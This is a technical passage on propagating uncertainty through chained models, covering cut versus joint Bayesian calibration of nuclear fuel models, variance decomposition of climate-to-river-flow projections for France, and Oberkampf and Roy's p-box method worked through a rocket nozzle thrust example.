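The cut discards the information that $z$ contains about $\lambda$. If the 15 settings of $x$ in the example are random values between −6 and 6 instead of all being 5, the slope of $z$ against $x$ is a measurement of $\lambda$. Joint calibration then gives $\lambda$ a standard deviation of about 0.03, while the cut leaves it at 0.1.

Suppose the true relation in stage 2 is $z = 0.9x\lambda + \theta$, but the engineers still use $z = x\lambda + \theta$. Apart from random shifts due to noise, joint calibration gives $\lambda \approx 1.09$ with a standard deviation of about 0.03, which is about four standard deviations from the true 1.2. The cut gives 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

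But joint calibration predicts $z$ better here. At $x = 6$ the true output is 7.4. The joint estimate gives 7.4 too, because the wrong $\lambda$ offsets the wrong formula, and the cut gives 8.1 with a standard deviation of 0.6. So an engineer who only wants to predict $z$, under the conditions of the tests, may prefer joint calibration. One who will pass $\lambda$ to another model, or expects somebody to replace stage 2, has good reason to cut. (The joint fit is not always the better predictor. Baldé and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Pierre Jacob and others in which cutting could give better predictions when a model was wrong.)

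The exact difference between the two methods is a factor that multiplies the probability of each $\lambda$:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{joint}}(\theta,\lambda \mid w,z)}{\pi_{\text{cut}}(\theta,\lambda \mid w,z)} = \frac{\pi(z \mid \lambda)}{\pi(z \mid w)}, \qquad \pi(z \mid \lambda) = \int \pi(z \mid \theta, \lambda)\,\pi(\theta \mid \lambda)\, d\theta .$$

The numerator, called the *feedback term*, is the probability of the final measurements for a given $\lambda$, averaged over the values of $\theta$ that seemed plausible beforehand. Cutting loses nothing when this term is the same for every $\lambda$. This happens in the example if every $x$ is 5 and the priors are flat, since $\theta$ can then offset any $\lambda$. The two methods differ when the prior favours certain values of $\theta$. In one such test by Baldé and colleagues, joint calibration did moderately better because the prior agreed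 well enough with the data, but they warn that it could have done worse.

In 2009, Fei Liu, Susie Bayarri and James Berger set out the general case for calibrating models in separate modules. This approach does not apply Bayes' theorem to all the data at once, so it can miss a conflict between the two sets of measurements. If $z$ implies a very different $\lambda$ from $w$, only the joint estimate moves. Computing both the joint and cut estimates is therefore a good check when the models are fast enough, because a large gap suggests a problem with one of the stages or its data.

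Cuts are also hard to compute. Martyn Plummer showed in 2015 that the shortcut for cuts in OpenBUGS, a widely used statistics program, did not converge to a well-defined distribution. The four steps above avoid that problem, but step 3 usually needs a separate long random walk through the values of $\theta$ for each $\lambda_i$, with a run of the model at every move. If a walk takes 10,000 runs, a thousand pairs take ten million.

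### Two chained models of nuclear fuel

Baldé and colleagues developed a cheaper method for a chain in ALCYONE, a French program that simulates fuel rods in pressurised water reactors. Stage 1 computes the temperature inside the rod, which depends on how well the fuel conducts heat. That thermal conductivity is $\lambda$, and the engineers already had a distribution for it from thermal measurements. Stage 2 uses the temperature to compute how the gases produced by fission behave, including the fraction that escapes from the fuel. Its parameters are $\theta$. (The full program also has feedback between its models, according to a description of the thesis project by CEA (2020), the French atomic energy commission.)

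Their central idea is to treat the parameters of stage 2 as a function of $\lambda$, $\theta(\lambda)$. In the two-line chain at the start of this section, where stage 1 gives $y = \lambda x$, this function is $\theta(\lambda) = 6/\lambda$, which equals 3.33 at $\lambda = 1.8$ and 3 at the correct value, $\lambda = 2$. An engineer who knows the whole function can correct stage 1 later and read off the new factor for stage 2.

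To learn the function $\theta(\lambda)$, the method picks a modest number of values of $\lambda$ from its distribution. At each one, it runs the model chain with many values of $\theta$ and fits a linear approximation to the results. Each component of $\theta(\lambda)$ has a Gaussian process prior, so what the method learns at one conductivity informs its estimates at similar ones. Because the approximation is linear in $\theta$ and every distribution is normal, the posterior can be calculated from a formula, without random-walk sampling. At values of $\lambda$ it has not simulated, the method gives a mean and a variance for $\theta$. Part of the variance comes from interpolating between the chosen values of $\lambda$ and shrinks as more are added. The rest comes from the limited measurements and shrinks mainly with more experiments.

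Baldé and colleagues tested the method on invented problems whose right answers they could calculate. They used the example above, with $x$ fixed at 5 and with $x$ varying, and a problem with two unknown parameters and 30 measurements. With ten values of $\lambda$, the method reproduced the cut distribution well in the middle of the range and less well at the edges, where there were few simulated values. With $x$ fixed at 5, it also underestimated the spread of $\theta$. This may be partly because the method fits the same measurements once for every chosen $\lambda$ and treats the noise as independent each time. In the extreme case where $\theta$ hardly changes with $\lambda$, 15 measurements used at ten values of $\lambda$ would count as 150.

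These tests are favourable to the method because stage 2 was exactly linear in $\theta$ and calibration used the same equations that had generated the data. So they show that the method computes the cut distribution accurately, but not how well a cut protects $\lambda$ from a faulty stage 2.

The paper leaves the nuclear application for later, but Baldé, Damblin and colleagues (2023) present a first version in their French conference slides, *Calage bayésien pour la quantification de l'incertitude conditionnelle des paramètres d'entrée*. They began with 11 uncertain parameters in the gas model and kept the 4 most influential. They then ran 160,000 simulations (200 for each of 40 measurements at each of 20 conductivities), which took two months. The resulting $\theta(\lambda)$ predicted the parameters well at conductivities they had not simulated, although its intervals were sometimes too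 narrow. In a conference abstract from the same autumn, *Bayesian Calibration for the Quantification of Conditional Uncertainty of Input Parameters*, Baldé (2023) concludes from the shape of $\theta(\lambda)$ that engineers need to calibrate the gas model conditionally on $\lambda$.

The slides also compare the calibrated chain's results at the nominal conductivity and at 5% above and below it. The predicted gas releases for the 40 measurements were about the same in all three cases, because the tuned $\theta$ compensated for the change. This supports the cut, since gas measurements that fit any of these conductivities provide little information about $\lambda$. It also means that a 5% error in the conductivity would not show up in the gas data, though the error could still matter for a result that depends on the temperature in some other way.

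Reducing 11 parameters to 4 raises a similar problem, because a gas parameter's influence may depend on the conductivity. Baldé, Sarazin and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel-based parameter screening for conditional Bayesian calibration of chained computer models*, developed measures of influence that account for the remaining uncertainty in $\lambda$ and can be computed from simulations the calibration needs anyway.

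None of this work on the fuel models includes the discrepancy term, which the 2023 slides list as a next step. Baldé and colleagues write that engineers seldom use the term partly because it makes calibration much more complex and may expose a model's structural limits.

### Model error inside or outside the equations

The simplest alternative to a discrepancy term is to assume more noise. Smyl describes how weather forecasters do this by adding a random error to each step of a model when they combine it with incoming observations. If the added error is too small, the forecast relies too heavily on the model. Engineers who use a fast, simplified model can run it beside a detailed one, record the average and spread of the differences, and add both to the measurement error. In medical imaging, this let researchers use coarse grids without losing accuracy. The method corrects only for the difference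 between the two models, so any error in the detailed model remains.

Assuming extra noise in the calibration doesn't help much with the parameter estimates if the noise is independent from one measurement to the next. In Portone and colleagues' example, the gap between the straight line and the true curve has a standard deviation of about 0.12. Raising the assumed noise from 0.05 to 0.13 would make the predictions cover most of the data, but the estimated slope would still be 1.56, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, because the gap is a smooth curve and does not average out like noise.

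Kennedy and O'Hagan's term can represent a smooth gap, but it corrects only the output that people measured. Suppose a river model gives both the water's level and its speed. The river has a gauge for the level only, and the next stage, a model of erosion around the bridge piers, needs the speed. A $\delta$ fitted to the levels can't correct the speed, so it can't cross that handoff. Portone and colleagues also point out that a purely statistical correction is of limited use beyond the range of its data. (Oberkampf and Roy's method leaves the output as it is and adds the measured mismatch to the stated uncertainty.)

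Portone and colleagues instead put the uncertain term inside the model's equations, at the assumption they doubt. In the river model that might be the formula for friction along the bed, and changing it would alter the level and the speed together. In their example they add a term $c_2x^{\alpha}$ to the straight line. The true curve has both a squared and a cubed term, so single best values of $c_2$ and $\alpha$ would still be wrong, and more data would only make them more certain. They therefore give each a distribution and use the data to estimate its centre and width. The estimates for the original two coefficients then include the true values, and the 95% intervals cover the data.

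Someone still has to choose the form of the added term, and predictions far from the data depend on that choice. Physical knowledge limits the options; for instance, the term may have to conserve mass. Portone and colleagues also calculate how much of the variance in a prediction comes from the doubtful assumption, compared with the other uncertain inputs. They can do this before any calibration data exist, so a team building a chain could use it to decide which stage to test first.

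## Stages with several rival models: from emissions to river flow

The engineers who calibrated the fuel-rod chain had one model for each stage, but climate researchers usually have several, built by different institutes, that give different answers. A study that picks one model for each stage leaves out the known disagreement among them.

Suppose a water company wants to know whether its river will still supply a town in the 2080s. *Uncertainty sources in a large ensemble of hydrological projections* (Evin, Hingray and colleagues, 2026) describes the chain as far as the river flow, the first five rows below. The company has to add the last two rows itself.

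| Stage | What it gives the next stage | What a study with one version leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions scenario | Future greenhouse gases and aerosols | Other paths that society may take |
| Global climate model | Temperature, rain and wind on a coarse grid | Other models' responses to the same gases |
| Regional climate model, or a statistical substitute | The same quantities in finer detail | Other treatments of local storms and mountains |
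| Bias adjustment | Weather series corrected for known errors | Other corrections that fit the past equally well |
| Hydrological model | River flow at chosen points | Other treatments of soil, snow and groundwater |
| Local impact | Days on which the town runs short | Other assumptions about demand and reservoirs |
| Decision | A new reservoir, repaired pipes or nothing | Options that nobody put on the list |

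The choice of bias adjustment method can change the projected result. Suppose observed summer rain has averaged 100 mm, and a climate model gives 80 mm for the same past years and 40 mm for the 2080s. An analyst who adds the missing 20 mm gets 60 mm for the 2080s, a fall of 40%. One who multiplies by 100/80 gets 50 mm, a fall of 50%. Both corrections match the past average exactly, and both assume that the model's error will stay the same in a warmer climate. *Ensembles and uncertainty in climate change impacts* (2014) says that the correction method may matter as much as the choice of global model.

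The atmosphere is also chaotic, so a climate model started twice from almost the same conditions gives two different sequences of wet and dry years. Climate scientists call this *internal variability*. Better models will not remove it, and researchers who have only one run of each model can easily mistake it for a difference between the models.

### From explosion to cascade

According to *Navigating Cascades of Uncertainty* (Smith, Wilby and colleagues, 2018), the climate scientist Stephen Schneider drew the widening range of results in 1983 and called it the "uncertainty explosion". Most people now use the pyramid from *Robust adaptation to climate change* (Wilby and Dessai, 2010), which starts with future society at the top and broadens at each stage down to the choice of how to adapt.

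The branches multiply quickly. Three scenarios, six global models, nine regional models and four hydrological models make 648 possible chains.

The stages add different amounts of uncertainty, although a pyramid diagram makes them look about equal. Ed Hawkins, of the University of Reading, redrew the top of the pyramid using real simulations of global temperature for Climate Lab Book's *The cascade of uncertainty in climate projections*. For 2016–2035 the choice of scenario mattered far less than the choice of climate model, but by the end of the century the scenario tended to dominate. He also notes that the range can shrink from one stage to the next. For example, heat stress depends on both temperature and humidity, and the uncertainty in the combination may be smaller than in the separate variables because their covariance is negative.

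In *The uncertainty cascade in model fusion*, Beven and Lamb argue that much of the uncertainty in these cascades comes from lack of knowledge and changes in character over time, so statisticians struggle to write down a likelihood for it. The runoff model fitted only to wet springs, for example, may be much less accurate in a run of dry years than its past errors suggest. Beven and Lamb also say that even fairly simple problems can produce wide ranges of output.

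### Splitting the spread among the stages

To find out which stage matters most, researchers run many combinations of models and apply *analysis of variance*, which divides the spread of the results among the stages. Here are invented results for three climate models and two hydrological models, all for the change in a river's summer low flow by the 2080s:

| | Hydrological model 1 | Hydrological model 2 | Average |
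|---|---|---|---|
| Climate model A | −7% | −9% | −8% |
| Climate model B | −16% | −24% | −20% |
| Climate model C | −25% | −39% | −32% |
| Average | −16% | −24% | −20% |

The analysis writes the result for climate model $c$ and hydrological model $h$ as

$$y_{ch} = \mu + \alpha_c + \beta_h + \gamma_{ch} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, −20. The climate effect $\alpha_c$ is the climate model's own average minus $\mu$, which is 12 points for A, 0 for B and −12 for C. The hydrological effect $\beta_h$ is 4 for model 1 and −4 for model 2. The *interaction* $\gamma_{ch}$ is the remainder. For A with model 1, the first three terms give −20 + 12 + 4 = −4, but the chain gave −7, so the interaction is −3.

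The average squares of the three effects add up to the total variance, because the cross terms cancel as they did in the law of total variance:

$$118 = 96 + 16 + 6 .$$

So the climate models account for 81% of the spread, the hydrological models for 14% and the interaction for 5%.

A study that used only hydrological model 1 would report a fall of between 7% and 25% and miss the 39% result. The difference between the two hydrological models also depends on the climate model. It is 2 points under the mild climate model A and 14 under the dry model C, so comparing them only under A would make them look interchangeable.

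Real studies rarely run every combination in the table. Suppose nobody ran climate model C with hydrological model 2. The average for hydrological model 2 would then be −16.5%, almost the same as model 1's −16%, only because model 2 was not run with the driest climate. A least-squares fit of the equation without its interaction term does better, because it compares the two hydrological models only under the climates used with both. It gives a difference of 5 points, but the full table gives 8.

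Evin and colleagues use a fit of this kind after drawing a smooth curve through each chain's results from 1976 to 2099. They take the curve as the model's response to climate change and the yearly departures from it as internal variability. This assumes that the response is gradual. For rain and river flow, they make the curves stiff so that slow natural swings are not mistaken for climate change.

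Without such a step, some of the internal variability (chance fluctuation in the climate) is counted in the climate models' share of the uncertainty. *Uncertainty in wind and solar projections depends on global and regional climate models* (2026) covers 31 pairs of global and regional models, and the shares it gives for both kinds of model include some internal variability. It also leaves out uncertainty from the emissions scenario, so its percentages are shares of a smaller total.

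### River flow in France

Evin and colleagues analysed Explore2, a set of projections that the French government funded to help water managers adapt. It combines three emissions scenarios, six global models and nine regional models, although only 17 of the 54 possible pairs of global and regional models were available. The 36 climate projections all went through the same bias-adjustment method and then into four hydrological models, giving 144 projections for each of 1,735 points on French rivers. The simulated flows leave out reservoirs and withdrawals, which a water company would still have to model.

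This is how the spread in the projected changes for 2071–2099 divides:

| | Low flows | Mean annual flow | High flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions scenario | Largest source; 40–60% or more in the south | 20–40% or more in the southern half | Negligible |
| Global models | Well below the regional models | Important except in the south-east | About equal to the regional models |
| Regional models | 20–40% or more in the east | 40–60% or more in the east | With the global models, most of the spread |
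| Hydrological models | 20–40% or more in the north-west and the Alps | 10–20% or more around Paris | Small |
| Unexplained | 10–40% | Mostly 20–40% | 20–40%, and over 60% at some points |

Physics explains most of the pattern. In most of France, rivers are lowest in summer, when the soil is dry and evaporation controls how much water remains. Evaporation depends on temperature, which depends on emissions. Floods depend on extreme rain, and the climate models disagree about extreme rain under any scenario. In the highest Alps, rivers are lowest in winter because the precipitation falls as snow, so differences in how the hydrological models treat snow matter more there. Where deep aquifers feed a river all year, the scenario matters less, and differences in how the models represent groundwater storage matter more.

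Under the high-emissions scenario, the middle projection for low flows is a fall of about 10% in the north and 45–60% in much of the south. The chains consistently project a fall in low flows for most southern regions. For high flows, they differ even on the direction of change. The driest chains give falls of up to 75% in the south, and the wettest give rises of up to 75% in the north.

The percentages depend on the study's design as well as on the rivers. Explore2 uses only one bias-adjustment method, so that stage has no share, however much it matters. The scenario's share depends on which three scenarios the researchers included and would probably be smaller without the highest one. The large unexplained portion for high flows includes interactions that the fit leaves out, like the one between C and model 2 above.

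In single years, internal variability was often more than twice as large as the disagreement among the chains, but it shrinks when years are averaged. If flows in one year typically differ from the trend by 40%, the average of 30 independent years differs by only about 7%. A manager worried about one terrible summer would therefore face the 40% figure, while one planning average supply over a generation would face something closer to 7%.

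Other studies divide the chain differently. *How Do Modeling Decisions Affect the Spread Among Hydrologic Climate Change Projections?* (2019), by Chegwidden, Nijssen and colleagues, used 160 simulations that varied four steps of the chain, with two emissions pathways and ten global models. Evin and colleagues cite it among the studies in which hydrological models can contribute substantially to the uncertainty, and say their own results broadly agree with it. Hydrologists who repeated this kind of analysis on subsets of their global models found that five or fewer were likely to underestimate the total uncertainty, and they recommended using at least ten.

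### Why the range of models is not a range of probabilities

The middle 90% of 144 projections does not necessarily have a 90% chance of containing the actual outcome. The models are the ones that institutes had the money and reasons to build, not a random sample of all possible models, and some share code, data and assumptions.

If we add climate model B to the invented table again as a fourth model under another name, the variance due to climate models drops from 96 to 72. The forecast looks more certain, although the duplicate adds no information.

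Shared omissions do not show up in the spread. If all six chains lack a process that would cut the flow by another 10 points, every result is 10 points too high and the variance is still 118. *Ensembles and uncertainty in climate change impacts* warns that models with common errors and omissions can give unrepresentative estimates of uncertainty. It mentions that some crop models leave out the direct effect of heat on flowering, when a hot day can do great damage. It adds that studies sample the most severe warming less than moderate warming.

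So the real change may lie outside the range. A range can also be too wide if it includes a bad model. Smith and colleagues point out that even the large international comparison projects can't try every combination of models. They also warn against relying on the average of all the runs, which can hide the extremes or two separate clusters of results. Hawkins saw a strong hint of two clusters in his plot for the highest-emissions scenario.

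### What the people who use the projections learn

Lorenz, Dessai and colleagues (2013), in *The communication of physical science uncertainty in European National Adaptation Strategies*, examined the climate adaptation plans of ten national and regional governments. They gave each plan 0, 1 or 2 points for how it treated the uncertainty at each of six stages of the cascade. Germany scored 10 out of 12 and Finland 9. No other plan scored more than 3, and half scored 2 or less.

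Eight plans mentioned uncertainty about emissions and eight mentioned uncertainty in the climate models. Only two mentioned uncertainty in regional projections and two in the impact models, which are stages that contribute much of the spread in French low flows. Lorenz and colleagues wrote that selective reporting could create "a false sense of certainty". England's plan gave no ranges for any value, although British scientists had produced probabilistic climate projections in 2009, so a lack of science can't explain the omission. The review covers only plans available in English by mid-2012, and a plan may omit what its writers knew well.

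Specialists have difficulty too. EQUIP, a three-year British project, brought together climate modellers, statisticians and people who model impacts on crops and oceans. Wesselink, Challinor and colleagues (2014), in *Equipped to deal with uncertainty in climate and impacts predictions*, used questionnaires to have project members review their own and one another's papers. Four of the papers calculated uncertainties for some part of the cascade.

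The reviewers disagreed about how much of the uncertainty the papers had quantified. For one paper, one respondent judged that the method had mostly quantified all the important sources of uncertainty, and another that it had quantified none. The two statisticians never judged a source "majority quantified", but this made up between 20% and 63% of the other respondents' answers. Even so, most respondents were confident in the papers' conclusions. Authors expressed high confidence in their conclusions in six of eight cases, but in four of those six they had low confidence in their own assessment of the uncertainty.

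This experiment was small, with 11 respondents who all worked on the same project. The confident authors may have been right, since a scientist can have good grounds for a conclusion that error bars don't capture. But a reader who assumed that a confident author's uncertainties had been counted would often have been wrong here.

Wesselink and colleagues recommend reporting the conditions with the result. In their crop example, they would report that higher temperatures reduce yield by making crops mature sooner, and that in the models extra rain makes up for this in 40–60% of cases, rather than only that yields fall by 10–70%. A farmer with irrigation can use the fuller statement.

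### Propagate everything, or start from the decision

Wilby and Dessai used their pyramid to argue for working in the opposite direction. The analysis would start with the decision maker's options, identify what would make each one fail, and only then assess whether the climate could change enough to cause that failure.

The water company's present reservoir copes with a fall in low flow of up to 20%, and three of the six invented chains give a larger fall. Repairing leaky pipes would raise the limit to 30%, and a new reservoir would raise it to 45%. Only one chain, climate model C with hydrological model 2, gives a fall of more than 30%. Without estimating how probable each chain is, the company could repair the pipes now, which saves water whatever the climate does, and set aside land for a reservoir in case the river keeps falling.

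Mearns, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Research*, present two developed forms of this approach. *Decision scaling* first identifies the conditions in which a system fails, then uses climate models to judge how plausible those conditions are. *Robust decision-making* tests many options against many futures to find the options that do acceptably in most of them. Their best argument is that waiting for a narrower range is "a fool's errand", because some of the uncertainty can't be reduced at all and much of the rest won't be reduced before the decision is due. A wide range also does less harm when the question is whether an option performs acceptably across it.

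The best argument for running the whole cascade is that the value of a stress test depends on which futures it includes. If the company had run only hydrological model 1, it would have seen no fall greater than 25% and concluded that repairing the pipes was permanently enough. The 20% limit of the present reservoir also comes from a model, which has its own errors. And an option that works in every future may cost far more than the risk justifies, as the cautious clean-up standards at Superfund sites may have done. To weigh the cost against the risk, people need some idea of the odds. Schneider (2010) took this side in his *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US Congress, arguing that scientists should try to agree on how confident they are in each important conclusion so that policymakers can manage the risk.

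Full propagation can be useful even when it gives a wide range. The 144 French chains differ enormously on how far low flows in the south will fall, but they agree that flows will fall if emissions stay high, and a manager there can act on that. For floods the same chains give little guidance, so it makes much more sense to start from the decision.

*Ensembles and uncertainty in climate change impacts* makes a similar distinction. It recommends starting from the climate models for broad surveys and where uncertainty is shallow, and from the decision where uncertainty is deep. The choice should also depend on the consequences of being wrong. A company can change its plans for repairing pipes in ten years, but it can't easily move a nuclear power station.

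For decisions that are hard to undo, Smith and colleagues describe looking only for the extremes, which takes less work than running every chain. British regulators ask developers of new nuclear plants to consider a credible maximum scenario, a plausible high-end case that has passed peer review. Experts may still disagree about what is plausible. A limit can also leave out a whole stage of the chain. In 2018, Québec's rules required dams to withstand either the 10,000-year flood or the largest flood thought possible, depending on the type of dam, but did not explicitly allow for climate change.

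## Oberkampf and Roy's account of total prediction uncertainty

Engineers who predict the thrust of a rocket nozzle or the stress in a storage tank often have only one model and a few measurements, taken under milder conditions than those they need to predict. William Oberkampf and Christopher Roy developed a method for this situation. The engineers measure how far the model's results differ from experiments, estimate how large the difference could be where they have no experiments, and add it to the uncertainty from the inputs and the numerical solution. They report the total as a probability box, or *p-box*, a pair of cumulative distributions meant to enclose the true one.

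### From Sandia to the 2025 edition

Oberkampf worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) gives examples of events that nobody can test at full scale, such as the failure of a nuclear plant's containment building or a transport accident involving a nuclear weapon. Engineers have to rely on simulation for these events, but researchers could not yet name all the steps that verification and validation required.

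Oberkampf and Roy set out such steps in their 2010 book, *Verification and Validation in Scientific Computing*, and summarised them in a paper the next year. They took the p-box from *probability bounds analysis*, which Scott Ferson and his colleagues had developed. The book's second edition, *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Computing* (2025), includes new material on how to assess a model's accuracy and on what managers are responsible for when their organisations rely on simulation.

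### The steps

1. List every source of uncertainty in the inputs, the numerical solution and the model form. An input counts as uncertain unless there is strong evidence that it hardly affects the quantity of interest.
2. Describe each source mathematically. Random variation gets a probability distribution and lack of knowledge gets an interval. A mixture of the two gets a distribution whose mean, for example, could be anywhere in an interval.
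3. Estimate the numerical error by refining the grid, multiply it by a safety factor and treat it as an interval.
4. Run the model many times in two nested loops to get a p-box for the quantity of interest.
5. Wherever experiments exist, measure the gap between the distribution that the model predicts and the distribution that the experimenters observed.
6. Extrapolate that gap to the conditions of the prediction.
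7. Widen the p-box on both sides by the extrapolated gap plus the numerical error.

In the outer loop of step 4, engineers choose a value for each input that has an interval. In the inner loop, they hold those values fixed, draw the random inputs repeatedly, and run the model for each draw. Each pass through the outer loop gives one cumulative distribution, conditional on the chosen values. The outermost edges of these curves form the p-box. Engineers don't average the curves, because the interval values have no probabilities to use as weights.

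In the two-flow flood example, the forecasters had probabilities for the flows, so they could give a single 13.4% chance of water going over the wall. If they knew only that the flow would be between 200 and 260, they would report a chance between 2% and 40%.

### Measuring the gap between model and experiment

The gap in step 5 is the *area validation metric*,

$$d = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left| F(x) - S_n(x) \right| dx ,$$

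where $F$ is the simulated cumulative distribution and $S_n$ is a staircase that rises by $1/n$ at each of the $n$ measurements. The result has the same units as the quantity itself. When there are as many simulated values as measured ones, $d$ is easy to work out by hand: sort both lists and average the gaps between them. If a river model gives levels of 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 m and the gauge shows 3.2, 3.3, 3.4 and 3.5 m, then $d$ is 0.2 m.

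The metric works with only a few measurements and needs no assumption about the shape of either distribution. However, it counts random measurement errors against the model, as Roy and Oberkampf acknowledge. If poorly recorded test conditions turn the model's prediction into a p-box, the metric counts only the area outside the box, so a vague prediction can get a perfect score of zero.

Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022), in *On the Failure of the Area Metric for Validation Exercises*, found a more serious problem. Once one distribution lies wholly above the other, the area is just the difference between their averages. If the gauge had shown 3.35 m in all four floods, the average would be the same as before and $d$ would still be 0.2 m, although the model would now predict variation that the river doesn't have. They showed that this happens in the worked example of a loaded beam bending in a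 standard from ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. They propose adding a second comparison with a simulation shifted to have the same average as the experiments, so that a mismatch in shape also counts.

Another objection, in *Quantitative model validation techniques* (2012), is that the metric has no clear threshold for accepting or rejecting a model. This matters less in Oberkampf and Roy's method, which doesn't accept or reject the model at this stage but widens the final p-box when the match is poor.

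To extrapolate, engineers fit a line through the values of $d$ from the different tests and read off its value $\hat d$ at the conditions they care about. They then add a margin $P$ for the uncertainty of the fit:

$$U_{\text{model}} = \max(\hat d, 0) + P .$$

$P$ is half the width of a 95% *prediction interval*, the range in which the next measured $d$ should fall, and it grows with distance from the tests. The maximum keeps a falling line from giving a negative error.

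### A nozzle that passes until the last step

*A Holistic Approach to Uncertainty Quantification with Application to Supersonic Nozzle Thrust* (Roy and Balch, 2012) applies the method to a nozzle that must produce at least 2,600 N of thrust with 95% confidence. A single run of the model at nominal conditions gives 2,785.9 N, which is 185.9 N above the minimum.

That run uses an effective exit radius of 0.020 m, which accounts for the slow layer of gas along the wall (the *boundary layer*) that narrows the passage. A separate boundary-layer calculation gave 0.020 m if the layer is entirely smooth, or *laminar*, and 0.016 m if it is entirely turbulent. Nobody knew which it would be. Roy and Balch treat the radius as one uncertain input to one model, but the boundary-layer and thrust calculations form a two-stage chain, in which the radius is the output of the first and an input to the second.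 In the single run, 0.020 m is a plug-in value, and the thrust of 2,785.9 N is conditional on laminar flow.

The other uncertain input is the pressure feeding the nozzle, which varies between firings around 6 MPa with a standard deviation of 0.075 MPa. Roy and Balch ran 100 random pressures at each of 20 radii between 0.016 and 0.020 m. Depending on the radius, the thrust that the nozzle exceeds in 95% of firings is between 2,647.6 and 2,714.4 N. The requirement has to hold whatever the radius is, so it is compared with the lower figure, and the nozzle still passes.

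If they treat every radius in the interval as equally likely, the figure is 2,688.8 N, which is 41 N higher. It rises because a uniform distribution makes the worst radii rare, and nothing known about the boundary layer supports treating them as rare.

For the numerical error they ran the nominal case on finer grids:

| Grid cells | Thrust (N) |
|---|---|
| 64 | 2,785.94 |
| 128 | 2,810.31 |
| 256 | 2,814.51 |
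| 512 | 2,815.19 |

The changes shrink quickly, and extrapolating them to an infinitely fine grid gives 2,815.4 N. All the other runs used 64 cells, and the result on that grid is 29.5 N below this value. Multiplying the difference by a safety factor of 1.25 gives 36.9 N.

The model form error needs experiments, and there were none. Roy and Balch generated the measurements from random numbers, so the example shows how the method works and can't show whether its answers are right. At pressures of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 MPa the area metric came to 23.0, 25.0, 24.0, 26.2 and 28.8 N. The fitted line,

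$$\hat d = 20.28 + 2.56\, p_0 ,$$

with $p_0$ in MPa, gives 35.6 N at 6 MPa. The margin $P$ is 9.7 N, so the model form uncertainty is 45.3 N.

(The paper contains a misprint here. It gives the statistical multiplier in $P$ as 12.71, which would make the margin 39 N. That is the multiplier for three tests. For five tests it is 3.18, which does produce 9.7 N.)

Here is how the result changes as each uncertainty comes in:

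| What the calculation includes | Thrust exceeded in 95% of firings (N) |
|---|---|
| Varying pressure, radius fixed at 0.020 m | 2,714.4 |
| Varying pressure, all radii equally likely | 2,688.8 |
| Varying pressure, radius anywhere in the interval | 2,647.6 |
| The same, less 45.3 N for model form | 2,602.3 |
| The same, less 36.9 N for numerical error | 2,565.5 |

The nozzle fails its thrust requirement. Roy and Balch put the chance of falling short of 2,600 N at 22%, but with a p-box they should say the chance is between about zero and 22%.

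How the radius is passed to the thrust model determines whether the engineers approve the nozzle. If they had kept the plug-in radius of 0.020 m and still allowed for model form and numerical error, they would have got about 2,632 N and approved it. Measuring where the boundary layer turns turbulent could therefore be more useful than any refinement of the thrust model.

A finer grid might also rescue the nozzle. With 128 cells the numerical allowance falls to about 6 N, and the computed thrust rises by about 24 N. If nothing else changed, the 95% figure would be roughly 2,620 N, a pass. (Something else probably would change, since the comparison with experiments also used the 64-cell runs.)

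The 82 N of widening also omits errors in the boundary-layer model that supplies the ends of the radius interval, because the example treats both ends as exact. The tests provide no evidence of how well the model does in turbulent flow, since they were all at pressures low enough for laminar flow. Roy and Balch say that their extrapolation doesn't cover a change in the physics between the tests and the prediction, and they suggest asking experts for an estimate in such cases. Extrapolating a straight line through Crater's errors for the small test pieces would have been no more reliable for the foam that hit Columbia.

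Roy and Oberkampf's 2011 example gives a similar result. The air in a wind tunnel must stay above 80 K to avoid condensation. One run gives 85.3 K, but the full calculation gives up to a 25% chance that the temperature falls below 80 K. The mismatch between the model and the example's three invented tests shrank as the pressure rose, so the fitted line gave a smaller mismatch at the untested pressure than any of the tests had. Only the margin $P$ brought the allowance for mismatch back above the measured values.

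### Handing a p-box to another stage

Suppose another team uses the thrust to compute the speed of a 200 kg sled after 10 seconds. If the thrust is steady and nothing slows the sled, each newton adds 0.05 m/s. The plug-in thrust of 2,785.9 N gives 139.3 m/s. With the widened p-box, the thrust exceeded in 95% of firings is anywhere between 2,565.5 and 2,796.5 N, so the speed exceeded in 95% of runs is anywhere between 128.3 and 139.8 m/s.

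This was easy because more thrust always means more speed, so the team only had to convert the two edges of the box. If the output rises and then falls, as it would for a device that works best at one particular thrust, the extreme result may come from a value inside the box, and the team has to search for it in one of two ways.

One option is to keep the intervals in the outer loop. The second team then needs the first team's separate curves, one for each radius, because a p-box alone doesn't show which curve belongs to which radius. It takes one curve at a time and runs its own random inputs with it. If its model also uses the exit radius, for example to compute the nozzle wall temperature, it must use the same radius that produced the curve. Otherwise it will combine the thrust from a laminar nozzle with the heating from a turbulent one.

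The other way uses only the p-box and puts the intervals in the inner loop. The team draws a random percentile, finds the range of thrusts at that percentile, and computes the lowest and highest outputs over that range. After many draws, the sorted low values form one edge of the new p-box and the sorted high values form the other.

The two procedures can give very different answers, because they make different assumptions about *dependence*, meaning whether the unknown quantity may change along with the random one. Roy and Balch illustrate this with a random $X$, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an unknown $Y$ between 0 and 1, and the output

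$$Z = (X + Y - 1)^2 .$$

$Z$ is at most 0.04 when $X + Y$ is between 0.8 and 1.2. If $Y$ is fixed or independent of $X$, the chance of this is between 20% and 40%, which is the range the outer-loop method gives. If $Y$ may depend on $X$ in any way, the chance could be as high as 100%, since $Y$ might always equal $1 - X$, or as low as zero, since $Y$ might be 0 whenever $X$ is below a half and 1 otherwise. The inner-loop method gives this full range. Treating $Y$ as uniform and independent of $X$ gives a single figure, 36%.

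The choice hardly matters for the nozzle, because the smallest radius gives the lowest thrust at every pressure. This is fortunate, because higher pressure makes turbulence more likely, so the radius may well depend on pressure.

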